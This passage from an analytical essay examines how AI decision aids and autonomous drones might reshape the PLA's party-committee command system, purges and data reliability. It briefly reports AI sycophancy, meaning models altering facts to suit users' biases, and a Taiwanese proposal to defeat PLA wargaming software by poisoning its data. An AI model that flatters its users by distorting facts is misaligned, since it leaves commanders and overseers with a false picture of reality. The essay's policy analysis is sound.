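Kania finds more flexibility. Since 2016 the PLA has run standing joint command centres in peacetime much as it would in war, so that daily operations also serve as practice. She describes command as centralised at the strategic level, with commanders at the front expected to use "subjective initiative" in confusing conditions, a phrase close to Mao's "conscious dynamic role". The theatre commands appear to be training to balance the two. She concludes that the amount of change challenges the claim that the PLA cannot adapt.

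Her evidence is stronger on structures and training than on behaviour under fire. Newspapers urge frontline commanders to show initiative, as PLA Daily did in November 2024, possibly because those commanders show too little. PLA commentators still write that the PLA has not fully resolved the "five incapables", the list of things that some commanders cannot do. The reforms she describes mostly left the party committee unchanged. Jaehwan Lim's earlier study found that the committees and commissars changed very little over the same period.

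Kania also sees a degree of technological determinism in the PLA's outlook. An example is Zhang Kejin's short comment beside *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (2026), a report on a Rocket Force brigade by Zhang, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng. Zhang wrote that the compelling force of advanced technology has never depended on human will, and that whoever masters new technology first holds the initiative. The same newspaper often repeats that people are decisive, and its editors evidently see no conflict between the two positions.

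Delegating to a drone resembles mission command only superficially. Under mission command, a superior gives an officer an aim and trusts him to understand its purpose and to recognise when the method no longer serves it. A drone has only a goal and some limits. If it is ordered to protect a tanker, it will keep guarding the same stretch of sea after the tanker has left, unless its programmer anticipated that. An army whose officers avoid using the latitude they have, for fear of harming their careers, might find it easier to give latitude to drones, but that would be a poor reason to do so.

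### A longer reach for headquarters

AI might also strengthen control from the top. In 2024 the PLA set up an Information Support Force directly under the Central Military Commission to run the networks that joint command depends on. Kania expects it to become the centre of the PLA's work on command and information technology. With enough sensors, links and software to sort the data, a theatre headquarters could follow Liu's formation in detail and change its orders in flight. Senior committees would then have to delegate fewer decisions.

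Chinese leaders have a political motive for wanting AI in command. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. These show what the PLA wants to buy, which may differ from what its units receive. In a later *Foreign Affairs* article, which Lim discusses, the three suggest that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

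Doubts about loyalty led the party to put political officers into its units. A drone does not raise those doubts, since it cannot defect or conceal its commander's faults. It will also stay within limits set by headquarters, as long as the software works. A leader worried mainly about disobedience could reasonably prefer a drone to an officer.

Central control is limited by how many decisions senior officers can handle. If a theatre command has 40 mixed formations in the air and each needs a ruling every five minutes, headquarters must issue eight rulings a minute. It can add officers, which again spreads decisions among many people, or let software decide which requests reach a senior officer. Software centralizes control in the sense that one program applies the same criteria everywhere, but whether a party committee has control depends on whether its members set those criteria. Central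 control is also vulnerable to jamming, because a force used to detailed instructions will cope badly when they stop arriving.

Central control also differs from collective leadership, although Chinese officials present the two as one system. If the theatre commander can direct Liu's drones himself, the brigade's party committee has less to decide. If Xi's staff can direct them, the theatre's committee also has less to decide.

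Collective leadership has already shrunk at the top of the military. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, according to Jaehwan Lim, the seven-member commission had only two members left, its chairman Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim writes that it can no longer function as a party committee. He suggests that Xi has left the posts empty either because he accepts the damage to secure loyalty, or because he regards the commission as increasingly ceremonial now that the chairman responsibility system sends operational authority through him and his staff.

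The technology for directing a war from one room lags behind the politics. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a study for the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, considers the "command brain" still distant. She lists political risk and bias among the problems, and finds it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

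### A digital chief of staff and five experts

One recent claim for machine speed in headquarters concerns a system that researchers led by Huang Bo of the National University of Defense Technology described in the journal *Command Control & Simulation* on 12 March 2026. According to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026), the system combines large language models with live battlefield data, and its designers have embedded it in a command platform that can support a battalion. It mainly identifies "critical information requirements", the unknowns on which a mission depends.

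The team tested the system in a simulated landing against five military experts who averaged 12 years of service and had experience of research on amphibious warfare. In the episode that foreign accounts describe most fully, an enemy armoured battalion began to move. The system compared this with doctrine and found that nothing was known about the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* reports that the system recommended reconnaissance, whereas La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026) reports that it assigned the reconnaissance units itself. The accounts differ on whether it acted as a staff officer or a commander. Its designers also reported that it recalled important data with more than 90 per cent accuracy when jamming disrupted communications.

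The meaning of the reported 43 per cent figure is unclear. According to CW Pakistan's title, the system beat human commanders by that margin, but according to its text, the command team acted 43 per cent faster than before. An aid can make a team faster even if the machine alone would lose to good officers. A ten-minute cycle would fall to 5.7 minutes if the team cut the time by 43 per cent, or to about seven minutes if it raised its speed by that much. None of the three accounts gives the number of runs or explains how anyone judged whether the faster decisions were better.

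Five people are also a very small sample, and the designers built the contest themselves. Foreign coverage is another reason for caution. Digi24 relies on the *South China Morning Post*, whose January 2024 report on a paper in the same journal was disputed. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* called the report a complete misrepresentation of a badly written paper and found no military AI in the paper. The 2026 paper clearly concerns a military system, but words like "deployed" may again have come from the news reports.

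The test has little bearing on Wortzel's argument, because a battalion commander in the middle of a landing would not convene a committee anyway. It is more relevant to changes of commander. The system learns from a commander's past decisions, and its designers acknowledge a "cold start" problem, in which it has no data to learn from because the commander is new or has no recorded decisions. Lim cites an estimate that only about a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have permanent holders and nearly half have interim ones. Each dismissal moves other officers up into unfamiliar posts. If the problem also affects aids for higher headquarters, these aids would work worst for the inexperienced officers the leadership most wants to help.

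Such software also has built-in assumptions about who decides. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes sample answers from a language model for command and control. Asked for the steps in making a combat decision, the model begins with the commander analysing the enemy, followed by judging the situation and drafting a plan. An officer who follows such prompts will take the matter to the committee only if the designers included that step. Kania notes that other PLA researchers propose command systems with several AI agents. One agent could check each order against limits the committee had approved, which would enforce them more reliably than asking a busy staff to remember them.

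### Purges and bad data

Lim attributes both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's distrust of his commanders. In Lim's view, Xi removes officers he doubts and hopes that machines will make up for them. Lim finds almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders, and infers that if they are being replaced, the leadership is imposing this against the military's stated position.

That inference is less certain than the counts behind it. PLA Daily belongs to the commission that Xi chairs, so he permits its position. The contradiction shrinks further if AI only advises. A leader can buy decision aids for weak commanders while his newspaper's position is that commanders must decide, and a headquarters can use those aids and still leave decisions to its commanders. The two would conflict if commanders who feared for their careers approved whatever the software suggested, because then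 nobody would be exercising the judgement praised in PLA Daily.

Lim's argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what the leader wants to hear. The leadership knows such reports exist, because its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn units against faking their readiness for war or inventing training results. If engineers train decision aids on false reports, or commanders enter them as inputs, the software will reproduce the lies and make them look objective.

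In the corpus, about 340 articles connect AI with the quality of data. The yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and another 71 appeared in the first half of 2026. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the following six months. But Lim found no article that connected the pressure to misreport inside the PLA with the data its AI would use. Either nobody there has made the connection or nobody is allowed to publish it. Lim thinks a ban on publishing it would be serious enough, because an army can't use its press to correct a problem that its writers aren't allowed to mention.

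Lim acknowledges that the problem affects some systems much more than others. A drone's recognition software learns mostly from sensor data, so an inflated readiness report will not make it confuse an airliner with a bomber. The danger to Liu's mission comes earlier, when the brigade committee decides how many drones to send and what to let them do. For that decision it relies on subordinates' reports of how many drones are serviceable and how well they did in exercises.

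Automatic measurement could help here. The Rocket Force brigade that Zhang Kejin and his colleagues visited used to score training partly from impressions. It now analyses data from its simulator, and a screen shows which team reacted slowly and where coordination failed. A company commander who had led one side told them that vague feelings about training had become clear. Falsifying such a record is harder than exaggerating in a written summary. But an officer can still choose an easy scenario, and an accurate record of it will mislead anyone who thinks the exercise was hard.

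Even with good data, software can still mislead a commander by telling him what he wants to hear. Liu Zhen (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that PLA Daily called for action against models that alter facts to match their users' biases. Kania notes that two researchers described a milder form of this problem in the same newspaper in January 2022, warning of a "cocoon" effect in which algorithms feed people more and more of the same information until their view of reality narrows.

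Both effects are worse for a committee than for a single officer. The case for collective decisions depends on members knowing different things and noticing different mistakes. If five members read the same briefing from a program that has learned the commander's preferences, their vote adds little to his opinion. A commissar with a separate source of information would be more valuable in such a headquarters than before.

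Chang Chih-wei, writing in a Taiwanese naval journal, recommends defeating Chinese wargaming programs such as "War Skull" (战颅) by polluting their data and deceiving them. He thinks the programs can greatly shorten the decision cycle and fill gaps in a picture of the battlefield well enough to find forces that Taiwan has tried to hide.

The purges may also slow the technology itself. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) warns that broad or sustained crackdowns could disrupt the expertise and long-term leadership that defence innovation needs, and weaken the integration of complex systems. A program that links fighters, drones and several headquarters depends on that integration. But Joel Wuthnow, one of the analysts Lim discusses, thinks the disruption is temporary and worries more about a later generation of commanders who are better qualified but less able to restrain Xi.

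### Deciding before take-off

A committee could also lead by deciding in advance. It would approve the aim, the limits and the powers it delegates, leave the flight to others, and examine the result. No Chinese author is known to have set out this position for air combat, but its parts are familiar. PLA Daily's writers, in Lim's account, already describe commanders who delegate "bounded autonomy" to machines and keep the power to intervene. Iida reports that PLA writers expect drones to do most of the fighting at the front, while people move to the rear to decide strategy and command campaigns. Decisions at that level usually allow time for a meeting, so people would be left with the work that best suits a committee.

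Suppose a war is in its third day, and the theatre command orders Liu's brigade to protect a tanker aircraft for two hours. Liu will fly a J-20 with four armed drones. The brigade's standing committee meets the evening before the mission. The limits in the table are illustrative because the PLA publishes none.

| Matter | Committee, the evening before | In flight | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
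| Aim and forces | Approves the task, one J-20 and four drones | Liu positions the formation | Whether the tanker completed its task |
| Jamming | Allows it anywhere in the assigned area | Each drone chooses the radar and the moment | A log of every signal jammed |
| Shots at aircraft | Requires the pilot's approval for each | A drone proposes, Liu approves or refuses | Each proposal, Liu's answer and the delay |
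| Lost data link | Orders the drone to hold fire and return | The drone follows the rule | When the link failed and what the drone did |
| Losses | Sets two lost drones as the point for reconsidering | The commander decides whether to continue | The commander's reasons |
| An enemy ship outside the area | Has not foreseen it | The commander consults if time allows, or uses his emergency authority | His use of that authority |

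The first four rows work well for the committee. Its members can decide whether to accept jamming in that area during a war without knowing when a drone will meet a radar. Their decision also covers more cases than any they could make in flight. By requiring Liu's approval for each shot, they protect against misidentification and accept that some good shots will be late. If the committee wanted more shots, it could relax the rule before the next mission, and the minutes would show who had done so.

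The fifth row is harder. After two losses, the commander in the command post can see that the mission is going badly and must weigh the tanker against the remaining aircraft. A committee could order him to withdraw automatically, but that might abandon the tanker ten minutes before it finished. If the committee leaves the choice to him, it has only specified when he must decide.

In the last row, the committee has decided nothing. Suppose the ship will stay within range for 25 minutes. The standing committee is small enough that it could perhaps confer by telephone, but attacking the ship would take drones away from the tanker, and the theatre command may know something about the ship that the brigade doesn't. The commander may have to act alone. Many such cases arise in war, and advance approval covers them only if the committee sets limits too broad to restrain anyone.

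Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a system from the state arms maker Norinco that sent out drones in a PLA exercise, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. A committee that voted to use it would be approving all of these steps at once. To govern such a system in advance, members would have to divide its work into stages and set a limit for each, which the system's design may not allow.

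The committee's limits also have to be written into software. The committee may tell the drones to propose shots only at hostile aircraft, but the software needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough to label an aircraft hostile. Someone on the staff or at the manufacturer sets that threshold, and the choice may matter more than anything the committee debated. If the software at that setting wrongly labels one harmless aircraft in 200 as hostile, it will make about two such mistakes in a week of peacetime patrols that meet 400 harmless aircraft. The committee has then accepted an expected number of errors, whether or not any member knew the figure, and left Liu to catch them.

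A committee that took this seriously would ask for the error rate and vote on it as a major issue. The readable rules that Ding and his co-authors proposed would suit such a committee better than a neural network, because members without technical training could follow what they were approving. A commissar who could judge neither the rules nor the network would only be approving what the engineers had decided.

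The purges also affect this method. Members who fear blame have reason to vote for the tightest limits, since nobody will investigate them for a shot that a drone did not take. Drones could then hold fire when the tanker needs them. Members could also protect themselves by approving vague limits, so that any mistake looks like the commander's. Chinese writers on accountability worry that sharing responsibility among designers, operators and commanders dilutes it, and a committee vote would add several more people.

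Limits that a party committee sets in private do not reassure an opponent. Wortzel warns that the PLA keeps nuclear decisions in human hands while pushing autonomy at lower levels, and that adversaries may misread which decisions people control. A foreign commander who saw one of Liu's drones fire could not tell whether the committee had allowed the shot, Liu had approved it or the software had failed, and would probably assume that Beijing had intended it.

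AI could improve reporting afterwards more than any other part of the committee's work. In the past, a committee examining a commander's use of his emergency authority would have depended heavily on his account. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026) describes an air force simulator centre where detailed flight data and a tactical assessment appear on the screen as soon as a fighter pilot finishes a difficult manoeuvre. If the air force recorded real missions in the same way, the committee could see when each proposal reached Liu, how long he took to answer and what the commander knew when he went after the ship.

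Such a record would give the commissar and the other members real power over a commander who had acted alone, and it could also protect a commander who had good reasons. It might make him more cautious, though, if he expected people with unlimited time to criticize a choice he had made in two minutes. The committee would need to examine the data as well as the assessment. If one program both planned and assessed the mission, members who read only the assessment would be checking the program's decisions against its own criteria.
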